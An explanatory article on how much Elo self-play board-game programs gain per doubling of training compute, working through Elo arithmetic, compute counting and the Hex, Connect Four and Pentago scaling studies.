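# Elo gained per doubling of training compute in self-play Go and other board games

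## Elo ratings, self-play training and how compute is counted

Self-play training produces a game-playing program without human examples. A neural network starts with random settings, plays a very large number of games against itself, and adjusts its settings based on those games. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017, learned Go this way. Go is a board game in which two players surround territory with black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) the same year, and KataGo, an open-source Go program by David Wu, later reached superhuman strength with a small fraction of the compute. Other researchers have trained similar programs on smaller games, including Hex, Connect Four and Pentago.

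All these programs start with random moves, so their learning curves can be used to estimate how many doublings of training compute separate random play from superhuman play. Training compute here means all the arithmetic operations used to produce the program. The number of doublings depends on the gap in rating points and on the slope, which is the number of points gained per doubling. If the gap were 3,000 points, closing it at a steady 100 points per doubling would take thirty doublings, or about a billion times as much compute. At 150 points per doubling it would take twenty, or about a million times as much. A modest error in the slope therefore causes a very large error in the compute estimate, which also depends heavily on whether the slope stays the same from beginner to champion.

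### What a rating gap predicts

The usual scale for playing strength is the Elo rating, named after Arpad Elo, the physicist who devised it for chess. Each player has a number, and the difference between two numbers predicts the result. If one player's rating is higher by D points, that player's expected score per game (a win counting 1, a draw one half, a loss 0) is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Under the Elo formula, players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 50 per cent. A lead of 100 points raises the stronger player's expected score to 64 per cent, 200 points to 76 per cent, and 400 points to 91 per cent, or odds of ten to one. Every further 400 points multiply the odds by ten again. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the AlphaGo Zero paper by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, prints the formula with e where the 10 should be, which would give only 62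 per cent for 200 points. But a caption in the paper gives 75 per cent for 200 points, which fits base 10, so its ratings are on the ordinary scale.

Only the difference D enters the formula, so adding a thousand points to every player in a pool changes no prediction, and the zero of the scale can be set anywhere. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, set zero at perfect play in Hex, using a program that plays small boards without error. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) sets it at random behaviour. Silver and colleagues tied their Go ratings to older programs and to AlphaGo's matches against human professionals. Fixing a scale to players of known strength in this way is called anchoring. Anchoring also helps correct inflated ratings, since ratings drawn only from games between a program's own versions tend to come out too high. A rating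 point does not represent the same amount of skill in every game. Strong chess players draw often, which pulls scores towards one half, and Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, remark that this compresses the chess scale compared with shogi or Go.

Large rating gaps are also hard to measure directly, because the weaker player almost never wins. A player 1,200 points behind should win about one game in a thousand. When Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, matched their Connect Four programs against a perfect solver, several of the weaker ones never won, so their ratings based on those games alone came out at minus infinity. The practical remedy is to include many opponents of intermediate strength and calculate the large gap from the smaller ones.

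Adding up the Elo gaps between successive players relies on an assumption about the game that can fail. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) gives an example with three players: A beats B 55 per cent of the time, B beats C 52 per cent of the time, and A beats C 90 per cent of the time. The first two results correspond to gaps of about 35 and 14 points. Their sum, 49 points, predicts that A will score 57 per cent against C, but A's actual 90 per cent corresponds to a gap of 382 points. The sum understates the gap here, and with other players it could overstate it. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) shows that fitted ratings can even put players in the wrong order when the game has a consistent order from best to worst. Some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, have no such order, and researchers have found similar cycles among Go programs. Near-copies in the pool of players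 make the errors worse, and a training run produces many of them because successive versions of the network differ only slightly. Elo is still useful for learning curves, but the gap between neighbouring versions is more reliable than the total from random play to the top, and matches against outside opponents are very valuable.

### From playing strength to slope

Behind the Elo formula stands an older and simpler one, the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each player a positive number, the strength γ, and sets the expected score of A against B at γ_A / (γ_A + γ_B). Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, offer a helpful picture, which they owe to the philosopher Toby Ord: each player holds γ lottery tickets, and a single draw decides the game. An Elo rating is the same quantity on a logarithmic scale,

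rating = 400 × log10(γ)

so a player with ten times as many tickets stands 400 points higher.

Now suppose that strength grows as some power a of training compute C, so that γ = k × C^a for some constant k. Taking logarithms gives

rating = 400 × log10(k) + 400a × log10(C)

This relation is a straight line on a graph with compute on a logarithmic axis, rising by 400a points for every tenfold increase in compute. A doubling increases log10(C) by 0.301 and so adds about 120a points. Conversely, a straight line that gains c points per tenfold increase is a power law with exponent c/400. Neumann and Gros pointed out that earlier researchers had published such lines without noticing that they were power laws, which are familiar from studies of language models. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, use the same relation for four board games.

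For a few values of the exponent, the formulas give:

| Exponent a | Elo per tenfold compute | Elo per doubling | Score with 2× the compute | Score with 10× the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | 60 | 59% | 76% |
| 1 | 400 | 120 | 67% | 91% |
| 1.5 | 600 | 181 | 74% | 97% |
| 2 | 800 | 241 | 80% | 99% |

When a = 1, the tickets are proportional to compute, so a program with twice the compute of its opponent wins two games in three. Jones describes a toy game, suggested by the researcher Paul Christiano, that behaves this way. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. If one player draws twice as many as the other, it gets the highest number two times in three. The mathematics doesn't require real games to follow this pattern, so the exponent has to be measured.

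If Elo rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, the predicted score between two players depends only on the ratio of their compute. Doubling should then bring the same advantage to a program that has barely learned to capture stones as to one that beats professionals. In a small game the line must eventually flatten, since no program can outplay a perfect solver. It has more room to continue in a game where perfect play is far away. Fogelson and colleagues point out that the win rate against a fixed opponent can never pass 100 per cent, while Bradley-Terry strength may have no upper limit. A graph of win rates against a human champion would thus go flat soon after the program became superhuman, whether or not the program was still improving.

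### One cycle of training

The network in an AlphaZero-style program takes a board position as input and outputs a policy, which is a probability for each legal move, and a value, which is an estimate of who will win. Both outputs are random before training begins.

Before each move the program runs a tree search, which explores possible continuations one step at a time. Each step, or visit, starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree. At every branch the search picks the move with the highest sum of two terms: the average value found so far behind that move, and a bonus

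U = c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where P is the policy's probability for the move, N the number of visits to the position, n the number of visits to the move itself, and c a constant. The bonus is large for moves that the policy favours and the search has hardly tried, and it shrinks as the visits add up. On reaching a position that is not yet in the tree, the search evaluates it once with the network and passes the value back along the path. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, gives a typical case. The network at first prefers a move that wins a pawn; the search runs into a dangerous reply, lowers its estimate, and spends more of its remaining visits on something safer.

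After a fixed number of visits, 1,600 per move in AlphaGo Zero, the program chooses its move according to how often the search visited each one. Some added randomness keeps the games varied. When the game is over, the rules decide the winner, and every position in it becomes a training example with two labels: the distribution of visits, π, and the final result, z. The trainer then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

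(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises the gap between the predicted value v and the game's result. The second penalises move probabilities p that differ from those from the search, and the third, scaled by a small constant, keeps the weights from growing too large. The program then plays the next games with the new weights.

Self-play training raises a network's Elo because search usually finds better moves than the policy, the network's immediate choice of move. Training moves the policy towards those better moves, so the next search begins from a better guess. The results of finished games keep the value estimate tied to the actual rules. AlphaGo Zero's trainer saved a copy of the network, called a checkpoint, every 1,000 training steps. A checkpoint was used to generate new games only if it won more than 55 per cent of 400 games against the best earlier network. AlphaZero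 dropped this test and always played with the latest weights.

### Counting the arithmetic

Since nearly every visit costs one network evaluation, a product of four numbers gives a good estimate of the cost of a run:

training compute ≈ games × moves per game × visits per move × operations per network evaluation

Neumann and Gros use an equivalent formula that calculates the number of positions from the number of training steps. As a worked example, AlphaGo Zero's three-day run comprised 4.9 million self-play games at 1,600 visits per move. Assuming a round figure of 200 moves per game, that makes about 1.6 trillion evaluations. Nearly all the operations in an evaluation occur in the network's residual blocks. Each block contains two layers that combine every channel (a grid of intermediate values covering the board) with every other channel over a 3 by 3 neighbourhood. On a board of 361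 points, with a multiplication and an addition for each weight, a block requires 2 × 9 × 361 × 2, or about 13,000, operations times the square of the number of channels. AlphaGo Zero's smaller network had 19 such blocks with 256 channels, so one evaluation took about 16 billion operations. The whole run therefore took roughly 2.5 × 10²² operations.

The formula leaves out the compute used to adjust the weights, which is small. In the same run, the trainer processed 700,000 batches of 2,048 positions, or 1.4 billion positions. Learning from a position takes about as much compute as three evaluations, because the trainer runs the network forwards and then works backwards through it. The learning therefore took the equivalent of 4.3 billion evaluations, less than a three-hundredth of the self-play. The test matches between checkpoints used more compute than the learning did. At 400 games for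 each of 700 checkpoints, they added 280,000 games, or about 6 per cent.

Self-play uses far more compute than learning because each training example takes hundreds or thousands of evaluations to make, and the trainer looks at it only a few times. The ratio of self-play to learning compute is roughly the visits per move divided by three times the number of presentations per position. By this rule, Braun's chess run, with 300 to 800 visits per move and about four presentations per position, should have a ratio between 25 and 67. Braun's totals, about 100 billion search steps and 836.6 million presentations, give a ratio of 40 after the same division by three. Silver and colleagues divided AlphaZero's hardware similarly, using 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate games and 64 newer ones to train the network. Neumann and Gros, whose programs ran about 2,000 evaluations for each backward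 pass, leave learning out of their compute figures.

An error in the compute formula doesn't affect the slope if it is proportionally the same throughout a run. If games last 250 moves and not 200, for example, every point on the curve moves a third of a doubling to the right and the slope is unchanged. Errors that vary during the run do change the slope. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes a schedule for KataGo in which a quarter of the moves at first received 600 visits and the rest 100, an average of 225; the limits later rose to 1,000 and 200, an average of 400. The network also grew from 6 blocks of 96 channels to 20 blocks of 256, so one evaluation late in the run took about 24 times as much compute as one at the start. Applying the final figures to the whole run would overstate the compute used for the earliest games by a factor of about 42, or more than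 five doublings. The early checkpoints would then sit too far to the right, and the slope would be too steep. Wu avoids this by counting the evaluations for each network size separately and weighting them by blocks times the square of channels. Similarly, graphs that plot strength against hours or training steps can be converted to doublings of compute only if the compute per hour or step stayed roughly constant.

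### Training compute and playing compute

A trained program also uses compute each time it chooses a move, and using more generally makes it play better. Braun tested the same chess network with several amounts of search. Its rating was 1,658 when it played its policy's first choice without search and 3,251 with 100,000 search steps per move, a gain of 1,593 points without further training. A rating therefore depends on both the network and the compute it uses per move, so a learning curve measures the effect of training only if that compute is the same at every point.

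Researchers usually try to hold playing compute constant by fixing the number of visits per move, which is fair as long as the network stays the same size. If the network grows during the run, as KataGo's did, a late checkpoint does many times more arithmetic per move than an early one at the same 1,600 visits, so part of the measured gain comes from playing compute. Jones found that in Hex, training compute and playing compute can partly substitute for each other.

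### Checkpoint curves and the compute frontier

Playing strength can be plotted against training compute in two ways, which generally give different slopes. One is a checkpoint curve, made by rating the copies of a program saved during a single training run and plotting each rating against the compute used up to that point. In Jones's Hex experiments, these curves had the shape of a flattened S. Strength stayed at the level of random play until the takeoff point, where the program first played measurably better than chance, then rose and finally leveled off. Larger networks needed more compute to take off but leveled off at a higher strength.

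The compute frontier is drawn from many training runs with networks of different sizes, and it shows the best rating that any run reached with up to a given amount of compute. It therefore estimates how strong a program can be trained with that much compute if the network is a suitable size. Taking the best of many runs favours lucky ones, but probably not by much. Neumann and Gros trained each of their networks six times, and the exponents hardly changed when they averaged the six runs before drawing the frontier.

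By definition, no run lies above the frontier, and a run that contributes to it touches it somewhere. Before that point the run is catching up, so it gains at least as much Elo per doubling as the frontier does. Afterward it gains at most as much, and usually less. Neumann and Gros saw this slower gain in their Connect Four runs, which kept improving well after they had left the frontier, although a larger network would by then have made better use of the compute. They conclude that efficient training stops long before a network has learned all it can, and they suspect that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero used networks too small for the compute available. If so, the last part of those two curves understates how much Elo a doubling could have added.

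Changes in the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, also affect the Elo curve of a long run. The rate fell in stages during AlphaGo Zero's training, and Wu lowered KataGo's to a tenth in the last day and a half of its 19-day run to maximise final strength. A checkpoint from before such a drop is weaker than a network whose schedule was planned to end there. Some of the gain that appears at the drop therefore comes from compute spent earlier, and a slope measured from just before the drop to just after it will be too high.

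## Hex: from random to perfect play on small boards

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells. Each player has two opposite sides of the board, and the first to link them with an unbroken chain of stones wins. Stones never move or leave the board. People usually play on 11 by 11 cells, but the same rules work at any size, so a researcher can make the game harder just by enlarging the board. A full board always contains exactly one winning chain, so Hex has no draws, which compress ratings in chess.

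Computers can also play small boards perfectly. Hayward and Weninger (2017) report in *Hex 2017* that programs had solved every one-move opening on the 9 by 9 board, working out who wins after each possible first stone. On 10 by 10 they had solved only two. MoHex, a program that searches for winning connections, plays without error up to 9 by 9, and Jones set its rating at zero. Unlike a Go rating, which compares a program with other players, a rating on these Hex boards shows how far a program falls short of perfect play.

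The first player can win Hex on a board of any size with correct play. Draws are impossible, so one player must have a winning strategy. If the second player had one, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy as if moving second. An extra stone never hurts a player in Hex, so both players would win, which is impossible.

Hex players usually cancel the first player's advantage with a swap rule, which lets the second player change sides after the opening stone. Jones left that rule out and had each pair of programs play equal numbers of games with each colour. A perfect player wins every game in which it moves first, so no program can expect to score more than 50 per cent against MoHex. However, perfect play does not quite guarantee the highest score against weaker opponents. The second player starts from a lost position and can win only if the opponent makes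 a mistake, so a program that makes the winning moves harder to find will win more of these games.

### Two hundred networks and 700 million games

Jones trained about 200 networks with the AlphaZero method on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. The networks ranged from one layer of one neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons, and the training runs varied in length. The compute limit for a run rose from 10¹² operations on the 3 by 3 board to 10¹⁷ on the 9 by 9. Each run that reached its limit left 21 checkpoints, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale so that every doubling of compute had the same number of measurements. The runs produced 2,800 checkpoints in all. Training took about 500 hours of computing on consumer graphics cards, and the fastest 9 by 9 run came within 50 Elo points of perfect play in about three hours on a single card.

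The checkpoints then played one another, with 1,024 games per pair and about 700 million games in total. Every program used 64 visits per move, both in training and in these matches. Larger networks use more compute per visit, so as the compute frontier moves from small networks to large ones, part of the Elo gain still comes from using more compute during play. Jones also varied playing compute in a separate experiment.

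Jones fixed the zero of the scale by playing the strongest programs against MoHex for 128 games each, and judged them to be on par with perfect play, which is nearly right. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) list the results of four of these programs as first player against MoHex on the 9 by 9 board. Three won 92.2 per cent of their games and the fourth won 77 per cent, where a perfect player would have won them all. If MoHex won every game in which it moved first, the better three scored 46.1 per cent over both colours, which is 27 Elo points below perfect play, and the fourth was about 81 points below. These shortfalls are small compared with the nearly 1,900 points between random and perfect play on this board.

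### The fitted frontier

Jones fitted one simple curve to the frontiers of all seven boards at once. It is flat at the level of random play, then climbs in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, then is flat again at zero. Writing b for the number of cells along a side and C for training compute, the printed parameters give

random play = 570 − 270b

incline = 510 × log10(C) − 430b − 4,400

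The fitted rating follows the incline between the rating of random play and zero, the rating of perfect play. The takeoff point is the compute at which the incline meets the rating of random play, and perfect play begins at the compute where the incline reaches zero. The following table gives both compute values for four of the boards. They could be off by a factor of about two because the printed parameters are rounded.

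| Board | Random to perfect play | Compute at takeoff | Compute for perfect play | Doublings between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 240 Elo | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 1 × 10¹¹ | 1.6 |
| 5 × 5 | 780 Elo | 2 × 10¹¹ | 7 × 10¹² | 5.1 |
| 7 × 7 | 1,320 Elo | 9 × 10¹¹ | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 8.6 |
| 9 × 9 | 1,860 Elo | 4 × 10¹² | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 12.1 |

In the text of the paper, Jones rounds the slope from 510 to 500 Elo per tenfold increase in compute. Dividing by 3.32 converts these slopes to 154 and 151 Elo per doubling. On the 9 by 9 board, gaining 1,860 points at 154 per doubling takes 12.1 doublings. Jones uses a rounder gap of 2,000 points in an appendix, which would take 13.3 doublings at the rounded slope. A program thus needs between 4,000 and 10,000 times its takeoff compute to play 9 by 9 Hex perfectly.

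This count starts at the takeoff point and excludes the compute used before it. A network that has used a thousandth of its takeoff compute is ten doublings away from takeoff, and on the fitted curve none of those doublings would raise its rating. An average slope measured from the start of training would therefore be lower than 150 Elo per doubling, and would depend on where the researcher started counting.

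Jones reports that each step up in board size multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by seven, which matches the factor of 10^(430/510) implied by the table of parameters. Two other figures in the text differ from the table by more than rounding can explain. In the text, the gap between random and perfect play grows by 500 Elo per step, but the table implies 270. The text also gives a fourfold rise in takeoff compute per step, but the table implies a factor of 10^((430 − 270)/510), or about 2.1.

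The figures in the text also conflict with one another. If perfect play needs seven times as much compute with each step up in board size and takeoff needs four times as much, the ratio between them grows by a factor of only 1.75. At 500 Elo per tenfold increase in compute, that adds about 120 Elo, far short of the 500 stated in the text. The parameters in the table are safer to use because they are consistent with one another and imply a climb on the 9 by 9 board close to the 2,000 points in the appendix. The discrepancy doesn't affect the slope, which is the same in the text and the table apart from rounding.

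### Two games in three

Jones says that a program needs about twice its opponent's compute to win two-thirds of the time. At the fitted slope, doubling compute gives a lead of 154 points, which corresponds to winning 71 per cent of the time. Winning two-thirds takes a lead of only 120 points, or about 1.7 times the opponent's compute. This difference hardly matters in a single match, but it accumulates along the curve. At 120 points per doubling, the climb of 1,860 points would take 15.4 doublings, or ten times as much compute as at the fitted slope.

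The fraction two-thirds comes from Christiano's toy game, in which the highest random number wins. If one player draws n numbers and the other draws m, each of the n + m numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins with probability n / (n + m). This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the number of draws as each player's strength.

Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, prove a general form of this result. Keeping the best of several independent attempts gains exactly 400 Elo for every tenfold increase in the number of attempts, for any continuous distribution of scores. They compare this rate with the gains of AI agents working on open-ended programming and research problems. An agent that gains less than 400 Elo from ten times as much work would do better to start over several times and keep the best result. Several of the agents they tested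 beat that rate early in a session, but at the largest budgets all of them fell below it in the pooled results.

For Hex, Jones speculated that each program might in effect hold a pool of strategies proportional to its compute, and that the program drawing the better strategy wins. The paper treats the resemblance between this model and its results as a coincidence until there is evidence from other games, and the fitted slope is steeper than the model predicts. At 510 Elo per tenfold increase in compute, strength grows as compute to the power 1.275, so doubling compute multiplies the effective pool by 2.4 instead of 2. Extra training compute apparently helps more than additional independent draws would. This is plausible because each round of self-play builds on what the network has already learned, although the larger networks also use more compute during play, which may account for part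 of the excess. Neumann and Gros later measured lower exponents in Connect Four and Pentago, so the exponent varies between games.

### How constant the slope is

Neumann and Gros summarise the Hex result as a coefficient that stays the same on every board size. Some of this constancy is an assumption, because Jones fitted a formula with a single slope for all the boards and a straight incline on each. Better evidence is that the curve predicted the frontiers of the larger boards well when Jones fitted it to the smaller ones alone, and the error shrank roughly exponentially with each board added to the fit. A slope that changed much with board size would have made those predictions inaccurate. The smallest boards contribute little to this test, because Elo on the 3 by 3 board climbs for less than two doublings of compute.

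The measured frontier for each board size is an S-curve that flattens gradually at both ends. Each doubling of compute therefore adds less than the fitted 150 Elo just after takeoff and just before perfect play, and probably somewhat more in between. On the 9 by 9 board, the straight part is long enough that a constant slope describes most of the climb fairly well.

Before the experiments, Jones thought ratings might jump when a network learned some key insight, but they did not. Individual skills can still arrive fairly quickly, as Lovering and colleagues found in the best 9 by 9 program. They tested patterns such as the bridge, in which two stones of the same colour have two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player fills the other and connects the stones. The researchers built positions that the program could win only by using such a pattern correctly, and tested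 checkpoints from throughout training on them.

Performance on these tests improved about halfway through training, and the program could use the bridge reasonably well about 60 per cent of the way through. The tree search found the right moves earlier in training than the raw network did, as expected in self-play. Elo can therefore rise steadily with each doubling of compute even if each skill takes only a few doublings to learn, as long as the skills are not all learned at the same time.

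Lovering and colleagues also found that in about a quarter of the relevant tests, the fully trained program still placed stones in cells that could no longer affect the result. It sometimes passed over an immediate win for a slower one. Training rewards fast and slow wins equally, and Elo depends only on results, so a program can come close to a perfect rating while playing moves that a human expert would find pointless.

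### Rating the programs against a single opponent

The lower part of the scale is calculated by adding up many small gaps, and the total can be quite inaccurate. A player 1,860 points behind should win about one game in 45,000, so a random player would almost always lose every game of a 1,024-game match against a near-perfect one. For a gap of 2,000 points, the appendix to Jones gives the weaker player one chance in a million, but the Elo formula gives one in 100,000.

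As a check, Jones rated the programs again using only their results against one top program. The slope rose to 600 Elo per tenfold increase in compute, or 181 per doubling. At that slope, a program with twice its opponent's compute would win 74 per cent of the time. Rating differences are about 15 per cent smaller when calculated from the full pool. Games against a strong opponent are a better guide to how a program fares against that opponent, while the pool is a better guide to matches between programs of similar strength. The gap between the two slopes is a reasonable measure of how much the answer depends on the choice of opponents.

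The second fit also widens the gap between random and perfect play on the 9 by 9 board, to roughly 2,150 points, so the climb still takes about twelve doublings (11.9, compared with 12.1 before). Stretching the rating scale doesn't change the amount of compute at the takeoff point or at the start of perfect play, so the number of doublings between them is a firmer result than the slope.

The code has a bug in how it calculates one of the search's constants. The bug probably affected the results, and it is likely why the constant c in the search bonus worked best at an unusually low value, 1/16. If the bug harmed weak networks more than strong ones, or the reverse, a corrected run would give a different slope.

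### No human players and no large board

Jones did not test the programs against people, so the data do not show where a beginner, a club player or an expert would fall between random and perfect play on the 9 by 9 board. Since no human can do better than perfect play, getting from takeoff to the level of the best human player of 9 by 9 Hex takes at most the twelve doublings. Many of those doublings could be above human level, or almost none.

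The boards are also much smaller than in games where people have long competed with machines. Jones notes that computers overtook humans at Hex on large boards only around 2020, long after programs had solved the small ones. The 9 by 9 board has 81 cells, against 361 points on a Go board, and reaching perfect play on it takes roughly a millionth of the compute used in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run. For a 19 by 19 Hex board, the fitted formulas give a gap of 4,560 Elo between random and perfect play, covered in about thirty doublings of compute and ending near 4 × 10²⁴ operations. That board is ten sizes larger than any in the experiments, and rounding in the printed parameters alone could change the compute estimate by a factor of three. The extrapolation also assumes that the slope holds for more than twice as many doublings as anyone has measured in Hex, and no perfect player exists for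 that board to set the zero of the Elo scale.

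## Connect Four and Pentago: a shallower slope

The AlphaZero method gains less than half as much Elo per doubling of compute in Connect Four and Pentago as it does in Hex. Neumann and Gros measured both games in the study that identified straight Elo lines as power laws. In Connect Four, players take turns dropping discs into a grid of seven columns and six rows, and the first to line up four wins. In Pentago, a player places a marble on a 6 by 6 board and then turns one of the four 3 by 3 quadrants 90 degrees, aiming for five in a row. Pentago allows up to 288 moves per turn and Connect Four at most seven, but Pentago games are shorter, averaging 17 turns compared with 25 for Connect Four. Unlike Hex, both games can end in a draw.

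Neumann and Gros used simple networks in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. They fixed the number of layers and varied the width from 4 to 256 neurons. Every program made 300 visits per move in both training and rating matches. The researchers trained each network six times with different random seeds because self-play results vary from run to run. They then rated pools of 1,326 Connect Four programs and 714 Pentago programs.

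The researchers used solvers to set the top of both rating scales. The largest Connect Four networks came within 10 Elo points of a perfect solver. For Pentago, the researchers gave their best program ten times as many visits and made it follow a four-terabyte database of perfect moves for the first 17 turns. In both games, ratings leveled off only as the programs approached these opponents, so the gains stopped because little room for improvement remained.

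Neumann and Gros also used the solver to check for self-play inflation. They added varying amounts of randomness to its moves to create opponents ranging from perfect to random, then rated the Connect Four networks again without any games between two trained programs. Elo rose with network size at almost the same rate as before. They published this check only for network size, so the compute slope is still based on games between trained programs.

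### Sixty-six Elo per doubling

The compute frontier was a straight line in both games until it neared perfect play, with a reported exponent of 0.55. Multiplying the exponent by 400 gives 220 Elo per tenfold increase in compute, or 66 per doubling. A program with twice its opponent's compute should score 59 per cent, compared with 71 per cent at the fitted Hex slope. A program needs about 3.5 times its opponent's compute to win two games in three, compared with 1.7 times in Hex.

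The difference becomes very large over many doublings of compute. The table also includes Oware, a game of sowing and capturing seeds, which Neumann and Gros cover in an appendix. The Oware figures are the least reliable because the largest networks trained badly.

| Game | Compute exponent | Elo per doubling | Doublings for 1,000 Elo | Increase in compute for 1,000 Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | 1.275 | 154 | 6.5 | 90 times |
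| Connect Four | 0.55 | 66 | 15 | 35,000 times |
| Pentago | 0.55 | 66 | 15 | 35,000 times |
| Oware | 0.37 | 45 | 22 | 6 million times |

The weakest Connect Four network in the comparison with the solver was almost 1,200 Elo points below perfect play. Gaining that many points along the frontier would take about 18 doublings of training compute, while gaining 1,860 points in 9 by 9 Hex takes 12.

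*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* reports slopes close to 66 outside board games, with 73 Elo per doubling of compute in Starpilot and 67 in Craftax, both single-player video games (241 and 224 per tenfold increase). The researchers rated programs by running pairs of them on the same 1,024 levels and counting the higher score as a win. They fitted straight lines to results from budgets between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷ operations, then trained programs with 10¹⁹. Both lines overestimated the final rating by about 80 points, roughly a sixth of the gain predicted for the last hundredfold increase in compute. Straight Elo lines can therefore be unreliable far beyond the data. These programs used neither self-play nor tree search, so the similar slopes may be a coincidence.

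### The best network size

To measure the effect of network size alone, Neumann and Gros compared networks after 10,000 training steps, when further training added little. Strength was proportional to the number of weights raised to the power 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago. Doubling the size of a fully trained network therefore adds about 105 Elo in either game.

The exponents for size and compute together predict the best network size for a given compute budget. Suppose that the best network for a compute budget C has N weights. Since it lies on the frontier, its strength is proportional to C^0.55. If frontier networks of every size stop the same number of Elo points short of their fully trained level, the strength is also proportional to N^0.88. Then

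N^0.88 ∝ C^0.55, and so N ∝ C^(0.55/0.88)

The exponent is 0.62 for Connect Four and, by the same division, 0.63 for Pentago. The networks on the measured frontiers followed these predictions closely, although Neumann and Gros fitted only the height of the line, not its slope. With ten times the compute, the best network is about 4.2 times as large and trains on about 2.4 times as many positions, because the compute needed to evaluate a position grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights.

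After training on the same number of positions, larger networks were always stronger than smaller ones. A small network can still lead at first because its positions take less compute to generate, but a larger network trained with the same compute overtakes it well before the small one stops improving.

If the same rule held for Go, chess and shogi, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero could have reached higher ratings for the same training compute with networks up to a hundred times larger. Neumann and Gros point to the long, nearly flat tails of both programs' learning curves as a possible sign of this. But a flat tail could equally mean that extra compute adds less Elo in Go at that level, whatever the network size. The two programs also used a different type of network on much larger boards. With Oware's lower exponent for best size, 0.49, their networks would still be too small, but by much less.

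DeepMind doubled the depth of AlphaGo Zero's network when it extended training from 3 days to 40, according to *AlphaZero Results* (McAllester, 2020). If the hardware stayed the same, the Connect Four rule would have implied a network about five times as large. A smaller network, however, chooses moves faster, which matters when a program plays against the clock.

### Possible reasons for the difference from Hex

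Neumann and Gros do not know why their compute exponent is so much lower than the one Jones found for Hex. They suggest that the type of game or the shape of the networks may matter. Jones varied both the depth and width of his networks, while Neumann and Gros varied only width. If wide, shallow networks become a worse choice as compute grows, using only those networks would lower the slope.

The training settings may also explain the shallower slope. To keep the results general, Neumann and Gros mostly used the default values in OpenSpiel, an open-source library of games and learning algorithms. They warn that tuning the settings could change the exponents, especially the number of visits, the frequency of training steps, and how often the program that generates games receives new weights. Researchers had to correct the first exponents for language models after adjusting the learning-rate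 schedule. Neumann and Gros therefore consider the existence of power laws in these games more important than the particular exponents.

Their own earlier experiments support this caution. In *Size Scaling in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Neumann and Gros (2022) found size exponents of 0.35 for Connect Four and 0.65 for Pentago after 2,000 training steps. Adding a third hidden layer and doubling the number of steps raised the Connect Four exponent to 0.43. The later study used 10,000 steps and somewhat different networks, and both exponents were near 0.88. Its Connect Four programs also chose their moves with some randomness for the first 15 turns of a training game instead of the first 5.

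The two games matched closely only in the second study, which weakens the suggestion that they belong to a common class with a characteristic exponent. Connect Four's size exponent rose by a factor of 2.5 between the studies, and its compute exponent would need to rise by a factor of 2.3 to match Hex. Some of the increase in the size exponent came from training the networks for longer, which should affect a compute frontier less. Still, better settings may well remove much of the difference from Hex.

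Neumann and Gros separately tested fully trained Connect Four networks with equal compute per move, so that smaller networks could search more. This removed the advantage that larger networks get from using more playing compute. The benefit of size was much smaller, and the largest networks no longer improved on the next size down. A slope measured at equal playing compute would probably be below 66 Elo per doubling. But Jones also fixed the number of visits when measuring Hex, so this does not explain why the Hex slope is steeper.

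### Common positions and Zipf's law

Neumann and Gros later examined whether these power laws arise from how often each board position occurs. Their study was released in December 2024 and published at NeurIPS in 2025. They ranked the positions in self-play games from most to least common. In Connect Four and Pentago, frequency fell roughly as 1/rank^α, with α between about 0.8 and 1.0. Word frequencies in natural language follow a similar pattern, known as Zipf's law.

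Branching alone can produce this pattern. In a simplified game where players choose randomly among seven moves each turn and no two sequences of moves lead to the same position, there are 7 positions after one move and 49 after two. Each of the 7 occurs in one game out of 7, and each of the 49 in one game out of 49. Frequency is therefore roughly proportional to 1/rank, although it falls in steps. In real games, the rules and the players' preferences smooth the steps into a line.

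Michaud and colleagues had already used Zipf's law to explain power laws in language models. In their account, a model learns many separate small tasks, starting with the most common, and a larger model learns more of them. Neumann and Gros found a similar order in AlphaZero's value estimates, which were less accurate for rarer positions. This is surprising because the common positions occur early in the game, when there is most left to calculate. The time a conventional solver needed to evaluate a position fell exponentially with its frequency rank, counting from the most common position.

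To test the connection, the researchers changed how randomly the trained Connect Four programs chose their moves in rating matches. With less randomness, the frequency of positions fell more steeply with rank and the size exponent rose. The programs' chance of picking an optimal move in a given position stayed the same over the range tested, so the researchers attribute the change to the mix of positions. The evidence is weaker at the least random settings, where a few often-repeated games supplied 75 to 90 per cent of the positions. Slopes from different studies may therefore also differ because of the amount of randomness in their rating matches.

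The explanation is incomplete. The simple form of the language-model formula predicts that error falls as a model grows only if α is greater than 1, but α is at or below 1 for these games. Board positions are also not separate tasks, since learning about one helps with many others. Neumann and Gros say that no full theory yet links the frequency of positions to Elo.

A network's value error can also be a poor guide to its playing strength. In the study that measured the compute exponents, Neumann and Gros tested networks on Connect Four positions from random games. Value error hardly changed with network size, even though Elo rose steadily. In the Zipf's law study, they used positions from the programs' own training games, and the larger networks were clearly more accurate. Much of the Elo gain may therefore come from better judgment of the positions that trained players reach.

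### Oware and Checkers: larger networks play worse

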